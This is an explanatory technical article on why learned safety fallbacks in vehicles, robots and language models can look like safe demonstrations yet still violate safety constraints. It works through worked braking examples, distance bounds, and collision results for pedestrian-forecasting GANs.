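# Learned Safety Fallbacks: Looking Safe versus Meeting Safety Constraints

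## What learned safety fallbacks are and how they are trained

A learned safety fallback is a trained behaviour that a system switches to, or produces, when its normal behaviour may be unsafe. Suppose a self-driving car can no longer rely on its cameras. It signals, slows and pulls over smoothly, as a careful driver would, but hits a cyclist on the way to the kerb. Another car in the same position brakes in jerks and stops at an angle across its lane, but hits nothing. The first manoeuvre looks more like the recordings of good driving from which such systems learn, but only the second met the safety constraint of avoiding a collision.

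Something close to the smooth case happened in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. A human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software then misread the impact as a side collision and commanded the car to pull over out of traffic, which is sensible after many collisions but was wrong after this one. According to Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), the car moved off about a twentieth of a second after stopping and dragged the woman some 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. The recall report does not describe the pull-over as a learned manoeuvre, so the case bears on fallbacks in general.

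Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state that such a manoeuvre is meant to reach. Koopman points out that the term is an overstatement, since the underlying standard requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not one that minimises it.

Learned fallbacks come in roughly three kinds. The first is a stopping manoeuvre for a controller. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) trains one that brings a humanoid robot to an upright standstill. The second is a cautious path for a planner to use when it finds no solution in time. *Safety-Oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes hand-designed paths for this purpose, but a trained planner can learn to generate them instead. The third is a language model's reply declining a request, though some deployed assistants also hand the conversation to a different model.

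### Fallback policies and backup policies

A policy is a rule that maps each situation to an action. In *Policy Library CBF*, Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) distinguish fallback policies from backup policies, terms that people ordinarily use interchangeably. A fallback policy is a candidate that its designer intends to keep the system safe for a short time, but software must still check whether it will do so in the current situation.

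A backup policy comes with a recovery guarantee, which is defined using two sets of states. The first is a set of safe states that the system never leaves while the policy runs; for a car, standing still off the road might be one. The second is a larger "recoverable" set. From any state in it, the policy must satisfy every constraint for a fixed time and have the system in the smaller set when that time ends. Because the system can stay there indefinitely, the guarantee also covers all later time. Abate and Coogan (2020), in *Enforcing Safety at Runtime for Systems with Disturbances*, add that the guarantee should hold under every disturbance within stated bounds. They also give two reasons not to run the backup policy all the time. Designers usually build it without regard to performance, and the region where they can prove it safe may be much smaller than the region where it would work.

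Any such proof holds for a particular model of the world. Kim and colleagues simulated a three-lane highway on which full braking was a valid backup policy under normal friction, then added a patch of black ice with a quarter of that friction near the obstacles. They tested four safety filters, separate components that check proposed actions and change or block unsafe ones. A trial counted as a failure if there was a collision or the filter found no admissible command. With braking as the only fallback, the filters failed in 62% to 78% of 100 trials at 10 metres per second. Kim and colleagues' own filter, which could choose among braking, a lane change to either side and the ordinary driving plan, failed in none.

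These manoeuvres were designed by hand. A learned manoeuvre has weaker support, because training alone does not prove it safe, even on the dry road. It remains a fallback policy until someone supplies that proof.

### What a safety constraint covers

A safety constraint is a condition that an output or its consequences must meet. Control engineers often write it as a function of the system's state that must not fall below zero, such as the distance to an obstacle's centre minus the obstacle's radius. The violation rate is the share of outputs or runs that break the constraint.

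Some constraints can be checked by inspecting a single output. For example, a steering angle must stay under 20 degrees, a reply must not contain a bomb recipe, or a tool call (a structured command by which a language model acts on another system) must not be on a forbidden list. Other constraints apply to everything that happens after an output. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shopping assistant that must keep the user's bank balance above the monthly cost of living. A series of purchases can empty the account even if each one looks harmless.

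To handle constraints on consequences, Pandya and colleagues define a margin, the signed distance between the current state and failure. In the shopping case this is the money left above the threshold. The safety value of a situation is then

V = max over policies of (min over future time of the margin).

V measures the closest the system ever comes to failure if it follows the best available policy from its current state. If V is negative, the system will fail whatever it does.

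By this measure a refusal can be an unsafe output. If a language model declines to steer a car as it approaches an obstacle at speed, its text is unobjectionable but the car crashes. Stopping can also be unsafe. Kim and colleagues simulated a hospital robot in a corridor with stretchers coming towards it at 3 metres per second. The stretchers filled the corridor and the robot's top speed was 2.85 metres per second, so stopping left it in their path and retreating only delayed the encounter. It had to enter a side room. The robot completed 86% of 100 runs using a filter with room-entry manoeuvres in its library, compared with 14% using the best filter with a single fixed fallback.

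On public roads, a car that stops can harm people far from it. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects incidents in which stopping caused the problem. In one, a driverless car reportedly stopped near a fatal shooting in Austin and blocked an emergency medical vehicle. The car had hit nobody, so a constraint that covers only collisions would count the run as safe.

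### What each training method improves

Training changes a model to raise or lower a measured quantity. Methods differ in whether that quantity includes the safety constraint.

**Behaviour cloning** trains a policy to predict the action that a demonstrator took in each recorded situation. Training reduces the expected number of mismatches between policy and demonstrator across the situations that the demonstrator visited, and this objective contains no safety constraint (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020, *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*). Zhou and colleagues observed that imitation methods of the time could not include an explicit safety requirement, even when the system's dynamics were known exactly. Imitation can still produce safe behaviour if the demonstrations are safe by a margin wide enough to absorb the copying error.

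In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a fallback into robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. They replaced every action in recordings of a prohibited task with a command to keep the arm still and leave the gripper as it was. They then trained the policy to reduce the average difference between its commands and these "hold" commands, while continuing to train it on permitted tasks.

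That loss has no term for whether the robot drops anything. Liu and colleagues instead applied the safety constraint when they selected tasks. Before training, they ran a scripted hold from the states where the fallback might have to take over, and kept only the tasks in which holding prevented both the prohibited outcome and any physical incident. Because of this check, a policy that resembled the hold was safe in those tasks. In simulation, the trained policy completed the prohibited task in 1.3% of takeovers, with no recorded incidents. Another method, which trained the policy away from the prohibited recordings without giving it anything else to do there, cut completion to 11.7%, but its incident rate was 27.5%, more than double the original policy's 12.1%. Incidents can also lower the completion rate, because a robot that drops the bottle doesn't put it on the rack.

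**Generative adversarial networks (GANs)** consist of two models trained against each other. A generator turns random numbers into an output, such as a pedestrian's path, and a discriminator learns to tell recorded examples from generated ones. Training adjusts the generator to make its outputs harder for the discriminator to distinguish from recordings. It penalizes a collision only if the discriminator has learned that recorded paths do not collide, which the method does not require.

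**Diffusion models** learn to remove noise. During training, software adds random noise to recorded examples, and the model learns to predict that noise by reducing its squared error. To generate a new output, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. A diffusion policy generates robot actions this way. The training loss does not include the safety constraint, but engineers can apply it during generation through guidance or projection. Guidance nudges each step towards a goal without guaranteeing that the output will reach it, while projection moves the output to the nearest point that satisfies the constraint.

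**Offline reinforcement learning** trains a policy on rewards, using a fixed set of recordings and no new trials. Critics, which are models that estimate what will follow from an action, guide the training. One critic estimates future reward, and a cost critic estimates future constraint violation. Training raises the estimated reward while keeping the estimated cost under a limit. Here the constraint is a learned estimate, which can be badly wrong about actions that the recordings do not cover, an problem called extrapolation error. Zhou and colleagues note more generally that methods which encode safety as an extra cost enforce it only approximately.

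A critic that sums scores over time lets many safe steps outweigh one bad one. Pandya and colleagues instead train their fallback in simulation on the smallest future safety margin, so a long safe stretch cannot make up for a crash at the end.

**Refusal training** applies behaviour cloning to text: it trains a language model on harmful requests paired with replies that decline them, raising the probability of each successive word of the refusal. Developers often add a stage in which people, or another model, compare replies, and the model is trained to favour the preferred ones. The safety constraint enters training only through these examples and comparisons, which usually concern what a reply says and seldom what happens after someone acts on it. Pandya and colleagues likewise criticise guardrails, the filters placed around a finished model, for learning mainly from textual proxies for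 harm.

### How a monitor hands control to a fallback

A runtime monitor checks a running system and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. The handover after the alarm is hard to do safely. For example, a drone told to land at once may come down in a tree or on a road.

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, make sure that a usable fallback exists before the alarm sounds. In model predictive control (MPC), the controller plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first and then plans again. Their drone finds its position with a camera and a neural network, which may fail on images unlike its training data (out of distribution). So they first identify a recovery set of states in which the drone can stay safe without the camera, such as having landed in a field.

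At every step the controller computes two plans. The nominal plan uses the camera and pursues the task. The fallback plan uses only the simpler sensors and must end in the recovery set within a fixed number of steps, for any wind within the assumed limits. Both plans must begin with the same action, so that after the drone takes it, the rest of the stored fallback plan still works from wherever the drone is. If the monitor then raises an alarm, the controller drops the nominal plan, runs the rest of the stored fallback and then switches to a simple recovery policy, such as leaving the motors off.

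The requirement also changes ordinary flight. In one simulation, the drone had to cross a road on which it could not safely land. It slowed down on the near side until it had a fallback plan that reached the far side. With a comparison controller that looked for a fallback only after the camera failed, the drone crash-landed in the road.

The scheme's safety depends on how reliable its alarm is. Sinha and colleagues tested theirs on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. The aircraft's vision network was trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings, then exposed to rain, snow and darkness. They set the alarm threshold using 100 calibration runs and tested it on 900 more. At a tolerated failure probability of 10%, no aircraft left the runway, and over 80% of the runs in which the fallback triggered would otherwise have ended in failure. The guarantee on failure probability assumes that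 deployment brings the same mix of conditions as calibration. The fallback was a planned braking manoeuvre, not a learned one.

An alarm that always sounds would trivially satisfy the guarantee, but the aircraft would never reach its destination. For this reason, *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) calls for reporting how often a robot uses each rung of its fallback ladder (stop, back up, replan, ask a human) alongside its collision rate.

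A system with a learned fallback must also estimate whether the fallback will work from the current state. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) studies this question for emergency stops. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* uses two learned scores, one of which is the probability of a successful stop, with a threshold of 0.90. The robot continues with its stopping policy only if both scores have passed at each of the last several checks. Otherwise, it switches its joints to damping and falls.

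### Why fallbacks run where data is thin

If the monitor works, the fallback runs mostly when something unusual has happened. Cruise estimated that a collision like the one in San Francisco, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Tandon and colleagues also note that driving data represents rare scenarios poorly. Recordings of normal operation therefore contain few of the states where a fallback has to start, and a model that imitates the recordings well on average may have learned little about those states.

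The monitor has the same difficulty. In *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026) report that earlier methods identify only a fraction of the states from which a humanoid's fallback can succeed, because the data is hard to collect, and tend to overestimate the chance of recovery from states outside that fraction. Feng and colleagues collect data more actively and count any state that remains highly uncertain as unrecoverable.

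Liu and colleagues found that testing a policy only from the usual starting point can miss failures. Some policies that others had designed to suppress a task left a stove off when they controlled the robot from the beginning. When the same policies took over from the original one partway through, they turned the stove on in nearly every episode after an early takeover and in every episode after a later one. The hold training avoids most of this by attaching the hold command to every stage of the recorded task, so it requires recordings of the dangerous task already under way.

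## A braking example: when resembling safe behaviour guarantees safety

In this constructed example, which is simple enough to calculate by hand, a car must stop before a line on the road. Crossing the line is the only way to break the safety constraint. A policy learns to stop from demonstrations that never cross the line. How often the policy crosses depends on how closely it copies the demonstrations and how far before the line they stopped. A closer copy can therefore cross more often than a rougher one if its demonstrations stopped nearer the line.

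### Four learned policies

Suppose the demonstrators stop between 0 and 1 m short of the line, with every distance equally likely. The policy brakes the same way but always stops 10 cm farther forward. Its stops therefore range from 90 cm short of the line to 10 cm past it, and it crosses the line in 10% of runs.

Now suppose that every demonstrator stops exactly at the line, and the policy copies them with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1 cm. It misses their stopping point by only 0.8 cm on average, but half of the errors take it past the line, so it crosses in 50% of runs. More accurate copying would not lower this rate, even with a standard deviation of 0.1 mm.

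The demonstrators stop 0 to 1 m short of the line. A policy that always stops 5 m short resembles them poorly but never crosses it.

For the last case, replace the line with an obstacle in the middle of the road. Half of the demonstrators pass 1 m to its left and half pass 1 m to its right. A policy trained to minimise squared error has to settle on one sideways position, a, measured in metres to the right of the obstacle's centre. Its average squared error is

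½(a − 1)² + ½(a + 1)² = a² + 1,

which is smallest at a = 0, so the policy drives into the obstacle. Always passing on the right would be safe, but the average squared error would be 2, twice that of the collision. An uneven split may not help either. If 70% of the demonstrators went left, the best single position would be 0.4 m left of centre, which still hits an obstacle a metre wide.

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) treats this averaging of distinct strategies as a separate problem from ordinary fitting error, with its own remedies. One is to learn the whole distribution of actions, so that the policy goes left in some runs and right in others. Diffusion policies can do this in principle. In practice they rarely produce clearly separate alternatives, according to Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*

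### Total variation and exact matches

To turn resemblance into a guarantee, one needs a measure of it. Total variation is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

TV = max over events A of |P_model(A) − P_data(A)|.

Here P_data describes the demonstrations and P_model describes the policy's outputs. "The output is unsafe" is one of the events, so the gap for that event cannot exceed the largest gap. It follows that

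P_model(unsafe) ≤ P_data(unsafe) + TV.

For the policy that stops 10 cm late, the two distributions share 90% of their probability, so the total variation is 0.1. The demonstrations never cross, so the upper bound on crossings is 10% of runs, and exactly 10% do cross.

The bound holds without a margin and without knowledge of where the line is, but total variation is very hard to make small. *Geometry and Stability of Supervised Learning Problems* (2024) gives an equivalent definition that explains why. If we pair each output of the policy with a demonstration so that the two are identical as often as possible, total variation is the probability that they still differ. A difference of a micrometre counts as much as one of a kilometre. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) notes that the total variation between two distributions, each concentrated on a single point, is 1 unless the points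 coincide. The policy with the 1 cm error almost never stops exactly at the line, so its total variation from the demonstrations is also 1, and the bound does not rule out that it crosses every time.

The same difficulty arises whenever a policy learns continuous actions from a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) analyses one setting in which the learner's average error shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of samples n grows, but its chance of matching an action exactly stays at zero. A language model, however, can match a demonstration exactly because it picks words from a finite list.

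### Wasserstein distance and the safety margin

Wasserstein distance gives credit for near misses. It is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the policy's outputs to turn their distribution into that of the demonstrations:

W1 = min over pairings of the average |x − y|,

where each pairing matches policy outputs x with demonstrations y. Shifting a whole distribution by some amount gives a W1 of that amount, as *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) shows for bell curves, so the policy that stops 10 cm late has a W1 of 10 cm. The four cases compare as follows.

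| Demonstrations | Learned policy | W1 | Total variation | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 m short of the line | Stops 10 cm later | 10 cm | 0.1 | 10% |
| Exactly at the line | Normal error of 1 cm | 0.8 cm | 1 | 50% |
| 0 to 1 m short of the line | Always 5 m short | 4.5 m | 1 | 0% |
| 1 m left or right of an obstacle | Straight ahead | 1 m | 1 | 100% |

By W1, the policy that copies best crosses the line five times as often as the one that stops 10 cm late, and the one that copies worst never crosses. A small W1 becomes informative only when the demonstrations keep a margin. Suppose that every demonstration stays at least a distance m from the unsafe set, which here is everything past the line. Take the pairing with the smallest average distance. Whenever the policy's output is unsafe, its partner is at least m away. Even if all the other pairs matched perfectly, the average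 distance would be at least m × P_model(unsafe). That average is W1, so

P_model(unsafe) ≤ W1/m.

If the demonstrators had stopped 0.5 to 1.5 m short, a policy with a W1 of 10 cm could cross in at most 0.1/0.5 = 20% of runs. A policy that always stopped 10 cm later than the demonstrators would also have a W1 of 10 cm but would never cross, so the bound can overestimate the risk. If a small share of the demonstrations stop closer than m, the bound still holds with that share added to the right-hand side.

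*Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2018) gives an exact worst case, taken from earlier work. The highest possible violation rate is the largest share of recorded points that can be moved into the unsafe set while the average distance moved, over all points, is at most W1. Moving the nearest points first maximises this share. If every recorded point lies exactly a distance m from the unsafe set, the share is W1/m, so nobody can improve the simple bound without knowing more about the data. If demonstrators stop 0.5 to 1.5 m short of the unsafe set, spread evenly over that range, a W1 of 10 cm allows a violation rate of up to 17%, slightly below the simple bound's 20%.

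If the demonstrators leave no margin and their stops are spread from 0 to 1 m short of the line, the same calculation shows that a policy at a W1 of 10 cm could cross in almost 45% of runs, by moving only the stops nearest the line. The policy that stops 10 cm late has the same W1 but crosses in 10% of runs, because it moves every stop equally. If every demonstrator stops exactly at the line, a policy at any W1 above zero could cross in every run, so closeness to the demonstrations guarantees nothing. The same is true of demonstrations under any equality constraint, because such a constraint leaves no room for error on either side. For example, two robot arms that carry one box must keep their grippers a fixed distance apart.

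The margin and W1 must be in terms of the same quantity. If the margin is in metres from the line and W1 is computed on brake-pedal commands, we can't compare them until we know how pedal errors affect stopping distance.

### What a discriminator can detect

In a GAN, resemblance means whatever the discriminator can measure. A discriminator scores each output, and training tries to bring the policy's average score close to that of the demonstrations. For a class F of scoring functions, the corresponding distance is

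d_F = max over f in F of |average of f over the policy's outputs − average of f over the demonstrations|.

If F contains every function with values between 0 and 1, d_F is total variation. If F contains every function whose value changes by at most 1 per metre, d_F is W1, by the duality theorem behind the training method in *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017). A real discriminator is a neural network of limited size, so F contains only the functions that the network can compute. *Wasserstein GAN* states that its method recovers W1, up to a constant factor, if the network can compute the best scoring function, and calls this a strong assumption.

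Suppose the discriminators in the braking example respond only to the average stopping position. The demonstrators stop 0.5 m short on average. A policy that stops 1.5 m short in half of its runs and 0.5 m past the line in the other half has the same average, so d_F is zero even though the policy crosses the line in 50% of runs. The result is even worse in the obstacle example, where the demonstrators split evenly between left and right. Their average sideways position is zero, which is also the average for a policy that drives into the obstacle.

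Closeness does bound violations if F contains a function f that acts as a violation detector, meaning that f is at least 1 on every unsafe output and never negative. Then

P_model(unsafe) ≤ average of f over the policy's outputs ≤ average of f over the demonstrations + d_F.

The detector must also give the demonstrations low scores, or the bound is useless. The total variation bound uses a detector that equals 1 past the line and 0 before it. The margin bound uses one that falls steadily from 1 at the line to 0 at m metres before it. Its slope is 1/m per metre, which is steeper than 1 per metre when m is under a metre, and correcting for this slope is why the bound divides by m.

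The bound also requires the true maximum over F. A poorly trained discriminator may give a small distance only because training has not found the scoring function that would give a large one. And a discriminator that scores each pedestrian's path separately can miss collisions between pedestrians, however well it is trained.

### Errors that accumulate over a run

A fallback usually makes many decisions. At ten a second, a car makes 1,000 of them in under two minutes. If each one carries a 0.1% chance of a violation and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one violation is

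1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

Keeping that figure below 1% would require a chance per step of about 0.001%. If the steps are not independent, the probability of a violation during the run could be as low as 0.1%, if all the violations fell in the same few runs, or as high as 100%, if no run had more than one. The total variation bound still holds when "unsafe" means "unsafe at any point in the run", as long as the total variation is measured over whole runs instead of single actions.

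In driving, each action changes the situation in which the policy chooses the next one. A car that brakes slightly late reaches the next step going faster than any demonstrator did. The policy has less to imitate there, so its next error may be larger, a problem called compounding error. When actions come from a finite list, as words do, earlier theory shows that the effect of these errors grows at most polynomially with the number of steps, and the right training loss can sometimes eliminate that growth.

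Simchowitz and colleagues proved that continuous actions can be far worse, under assumptions that look favourable to the learner:

- The demonstrator and the physics are smooth and involve no randomness.
- The system is exponentially stable. Any disturbance dies away exponentially fast, both with the demonstrator in control and with no control at all.
- The learner does not know the physics. It has n recorded runs and cannot practise or ask for more.
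- The learned policy is "simple". It acts on the current state alone, its average action varies smoothly with that state, and any randomness it adds is the same in every state.

They construct a family of problems in which a learner can bring its error on the demonstrated states down to about ε, which shrinks as n grows. Yet for any algorithm that returns simple policies, at least one problem in the family produces an expected deployment error of at least a constant times

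min(1.05^H × ε, cap),

where H is the number of steps and the cap depends on how sharply the policy may respond to changes in the state. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200. The result covers every way of training on the recordings alone, including offline reinforcement learning.

The proof uses two possible systems that would produce the same recordings, because the demonstrator never strays in one critical direction. The learned policy will stray slightly in that direction and respond, say, with an action of a times the deviation. At one setting of the construction, each step then multiplies the deviation by 1.5 + a in one system and by a − 0.875 in the other. Whatever the value of a, the deviation grows by at least about 19% per step in one of the systems. Taking no action would have been stable in both, but copying the demonstrator in the recorded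 directions cancels an interaction that would otherwise have damped the deviation.

When Simchowitz and colleagues trained policies on a system of this kind, the policies performed worse in deployment as training went on, while their error on held-out demonstrations fell. Random noise did better than every learned policy because the stable system damped the noise.

This is a worst-case theorem about a smooth cost. It proves that such systems exist, but not that a braking car is one of them. It does rule out a general guarantee that small errors on demonstrated states will stay small in use. Simchowitz and colleagues also identify conditions under which such a guarantee holds. If the learned policy itself keeps the system stable, the deployment error is at most a constant times the demonstration error. If the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path, the error grows at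 most in proportion to the number of steps. But if the system is unstable without control, they show that the factor by which the error grows can reach 2^H, up to a cap, for any learning algorithm.

### Action chunks and deliberate disturbances

Later in 2025, Zhang, Pfrommer, Simchowitz and colleagues offered two ways around the theorem in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. The first is action chunking, in which the policy predicts a short sequence of actions and carries them all out before observing the state again. If the system is stable without control, deviations shrink during each chunk, and the policy has fewer chances to amplify them. Zhang and colleagues prove that with long enough chunks, the error over the run is at most a constant times the demonstration error, regardless of the run's length. Their proof assumes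 that the policy would stabilise the learner's model of the system, though that model may be wrong. The guarantee does not hold if the policy predicts several actions but carries out only the first.

Chunking fails when the system is unstable. Zhang and colleagues found that chunking ruined performance in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. For unstable systems, they change the training data by adding random disturbances to the demonstrator's executed actions but recording the intended ones. In the braking example, this would mean nudging the car's brakes and recording how the driver corrects. The policy then trains on a mixture of disturbed and undisturbed runs. If the physics and the policies are smooth, and the demonstrator keeps the system stable, the error grows at most linearly with the length of the run.

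The mixture matters because disturbed runs drift from the ordinary path, and a policy trained on them alone can keep an error that more data of the same kind won't remove. Recording the disturbed actions instead of the intended ones was also a mistake, and it was catastrophic in HalfCheetah at high noise levels.

Lazzati and colleagues ask why chunking works. They prove that a policy can stay within an average W1 distance of ε from the demonstrator's actions on demonstrated states and still lose reward on the order of 2^H × ε over a run of H steps, even when the physics is smooth. If the policy fits the demonstrator accurately over chunks longer than k steps, executing k steps at a time reduces the factor 2^H to about (k + 1)^(H/k). When H is 20 and k is 10, the factor falls from about a million to 121. But a policy that chooses a new action at every step, using an observation from k steps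 earlier, has the same bound. They attribute this to the older observation coming from a point at which fewer errors had accumulated.

Their experiments partly support this. On 90 simulated manipulation tasks, policies that used the current image succeeded in 68.9% of attempts, chunking policies in 89.2% and delayed policies in 94.0%. On a harder task, hanging up a tool, the rates were 28.0%, 75.2% and 51.6%, so the delay gave only about half the benefit of chunking. Choosing the delay at random at each step raised success to 71.8%, which Lazzati and colleagues attribute to combining several predictors.

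These are success rates, not violation rates. Acting on old observations is also risky for an emergency fallback, because a car that brakes for a second without new observations cannot react to a pedestrian who steps out during that second.

Another approach is to round continuous actions into a finite set of bins, which makes exact matches possible again but introduces a rounding error that can itself compound. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, prove that this error grows only polynomially with the length of the run if the system is stable and the policy is smooth in a strong sense, meaning that in nearby states it chooses nearly the same actions with high probability. If the actions in nearby states are close only in Wasserstein distance, the error can still grow exponentially.

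### When the fallback starts somewhere new

Each of these bounds compares the policy with demonstrations over some range of situations, and it holds on average over that range. A fallback runs in the unusual part of the range or outside it. Suppose that a share q of the recorded situations resemble those in which the monitor calls the fallback. If the total variation over all recorded situations and actions together is TV, then within that share the bound weakens to

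P_model(unsafe) ≤ P_data(unsafe) + TV/q,

where both probabilities now refer to those situations alone. With a total variation of 0.001, the policy looks almost perfect overall. But if one recorded situation in a thousand calls for the fallback, TV/q equals 1, and the policy could be unsafe every time the fallback runs.

If the recordings contain no such situations, q is zero and there is no bound. The demonstrators' violation rate in those situations is unknown, so even a perfect copy might be unsafe. The margin m comes from the recorded stops, and a new situation may leave less room. A discriminator has had no examples of what a violation there looks like. The results on compounding error start from an error measured on demonstrated states, and deliberate disturbances add only states near the usual path.

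Suppose the demonstrators in the braking example all drove on a dry road, at a speed from which the car needs 10 m to stop, and began to brake 10.5 m before the line. A policy that copies them perfectly stops the car half a metre before the line. The policy then takes over as the fallback at the same speed on ice with a quarter of the grip, where the car needs 40 m to stop. It gives exactly the same braking commands as the demonstrators, so the distance between its commands and theirs is zero by any measure, but the car stops 29.5 m past the line.

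## Pedestrian forecasts and patient records from GANs

A program that forecasts how pedestrians will move learns from recordings in which people rarely walk into each other, much as a fallback learns from safe demonstrations. It is not itself a fallback, because it doesn't control anything. Researchers can easily count how often its predicted pedestrians collide, and errors in the forecasts also affect any robot that plans its path around them.

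### A discriminator that receives one path at a time

In *Social GAN*, Gupta, Johnson and colleagues (2018) trained a GAN to predict how people walk through a crowd. The generator takes 3.2 seconds of everyone's movements and produces the next 3.2 or 4.8 seconds. A "pooling" module combines information about everyone in the scene at the end of the observed period, so each predicted path can depend on where the others are and how they have been moving.

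The discriminator has no such module. It receives one person's observed path with a recorded or generated continuation and scores how real the whole path looks. Gupta and colleagues hoped it would learn "subtle social interaction rules" and reject paths that broke them. But detecting a collision requires comparing two people's paths, and the discriminator receives only one at a time.

Suppose two people walk towards each other in a corridor. In the recordings, each person keeps left half of the time and right the other half, but the two always make the same choice, so they pass safely. A generator that chooses each person's side independently reproduces each person's paths perfectly, but the two people collide in half of the runs. A discriminator that scores each person's path separately cannot detect these collisions. In the terms of the braking example, its class of scoring functions contains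 no violation detector.

Social GAN does better than this because its generator also has a pooling module and is trained with a "variety loss". The generator produces, say, 20 paths for a person, and training reduces the distance between the recorded path and the closest of the 20. This moves at least one prediction towards the path the person actually took, which usually avoided other people. The other 19 paths incur no penalty from this loss.

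In the original experiments, a version without the pooling module had a slightly lower average error on the longer forecasts, 0.58 m against 0.61 m with pooling. But in an artificial scene with two people walking towards each other, this version predicted a collision, while the version with pooling predicted that they would step aside.

### Collisions in simulated crowds

Kothari and Alahi (2022) made collisions a main measure in *Safety-compliant Generative Adversarial Networks for Human Trajectory Forecasting*. SGANv2, their successor to Social GAN, which Alahi had also worked on, gives the discriminator information about a person's neighbours at every time step. They compared it with Social GAN and with S-BiGAT, a GAN with an additional discriminator that accounts for neighbours only at the end of the predicted period. Such a discriminator could accept a prediction in which two people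 walk through each other midway.

The test used simulated crowds in which the true paths never collide. Kothari and Alahi turned off the variety loss so that the generator relied more on its discriminator.

| Model | Neighbour information in the discriminator | Collisions | Distance from goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social GAN | None | 24.9% | 8.9 m |
| S-BiGAT | At the end of the prediction | 8.4% | 8.9 m |
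| SGANv2 with an older type of discriminator network | At every step | 0.8% | 8.8 m |
| SGANv2 | At every step | 0.2% | 8.6 m |
| True paths | – | 0.0% | 8.6 m |

The pattern fits the corridor example, but the table probably overstates how much the discriminator matters in ordinary use. When Social GAN was trained with the variety loss, only 2.8% of its predictions on the simulated data contained collisions. The rate was 2.4% for a model trained with the variety loss and no discriminator. On real recordings, both models had a rate of 3.5%. The low collision rates therefore seem to come from imitating the recorded paths, with no contribution from Social GAN's discriminator.

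Another comparison separates the generator's contribution from the discriminator's. When neither part of SGANv2 had information about neighbours, 18.3% of predictions on the simulated data collided. Giving that information to the generator cut the rate to 4.1%, and giving it to the discriminator as well cut it to 2.9%. On real recordings, the corresponding rates were 9.6%, 3.9% and 3.1%. Most of the reduction therefore came from the change to the generator, though the change to the discriminator also helped.

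A collision rate alone can also mislead because a predicted pedestrian who never moves gets a perfect score. SGANv2 with the older discriminator network (an LSTM, which reads a sequence one step at a time) rarely produced collisions, but its pedestrians tended to stop instead of walking on towards their goals. Kothari and Alahi noticed this because they also measured the distance between the end of each predicted path and the person's goal. That distance alone is weak evidence of stopping, because these paths ended on average only 20 cm farther from the goal than the true paths, and Social GAN's paths ended slightly farther away still.

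### How distance scores hid the collisions

Most work on pedestrian forecasting at the time ranked models by a "Top-20" score. The model makes 20 predictions for each person, and only the one closest to the recorded path counts:

Top-20 error = min over the 20 predictions of (average distance from the recorded path).

A second score compares only the final positions. Neither score accounts for collisions, because each is computed one person at a time and 19 of the 20 predictions can go anywhere without affecting it.

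To show how easy this score is to game, Kothari and Alahi wrote a predictor that needs no training. It generates 20 straight paths from a person's last observed velocity by combining five directions (straight ahead, and 25 or 50 degrees to either side) with four speeds (from 0.25 to 1.25 times the current speed). In HOTEL, one of the five standard test scenes, its closest path was off by 0.2 m on average, versus 0.3 m for the best learned models in the comparison. Its Top-20 scores matched or beat SGANv2's in all five scenes.

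The fan's predictions collided 3.3% to 15.7% of the time, depending on the scene, compared with 1.0% to 8.3% for SGANv2. But some published models collided more often than the fan. Social-STGCNN did so in every scene, and 25% of its predictions collided in the worst one.

Kothari and Alahi propose scoring the closest of three predictions instead of the closest of 20. This removes the advantage of spreading guesses in all directions, but the score can still miss collisions. On the real recordings of TrajNet++, a benchmark built around people who interact, the PECNet model had the best Top-3 score, with an average error of 0.4 m and a final error of 0.9 m. SGANv2 scored 0.5 m and 1.0 m, which Kothari and Alahi treat as a tie. Despite its accuracy, PECNet collided in 10.7% of predictions, almost as often as a predictor that assumes everyone keeps walking at their current velocity (10.9%). SGANv2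 collided in 2.3%.

### Using the discriminator to repair a path

Developers usually discard the discriminator after training. Kothari and Alahi keep it and use it to correct predictions. If a predicted path collides, software changes the path in the direction that most improves the discriminator's score:

new path = old path − 0.01 × gradient of ½(D − 1)²,

where D is the discriminator's score and 1 is the score for a real path. The generator itself doesn't change. After five such steps per colliding path, the collision rate on the simulated data fell from 1.9% to 0.6%, or about 70%. On real recordings the reduction was about 30%, for example from 3.1% to 2.3% on TrajNet++. In the scene with the most collisions, 8.3% of SGANv2's predictions still collided after the repair. The extra work raised the computing time per scene from 22 to 77 milliseconds.

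An explicit collision check, not the discriminator, chooses which paths to repair, so the method still needs a written definition of the safety constraint. Repair stops when the discriminator's score passes a threshold or the allotted steps run out, whether or not the path still collides. A system that used these paths for control could run the check again and reject any that failed, but it would then need a fallback action.

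### Pedestrian and traffic simulation in 2026

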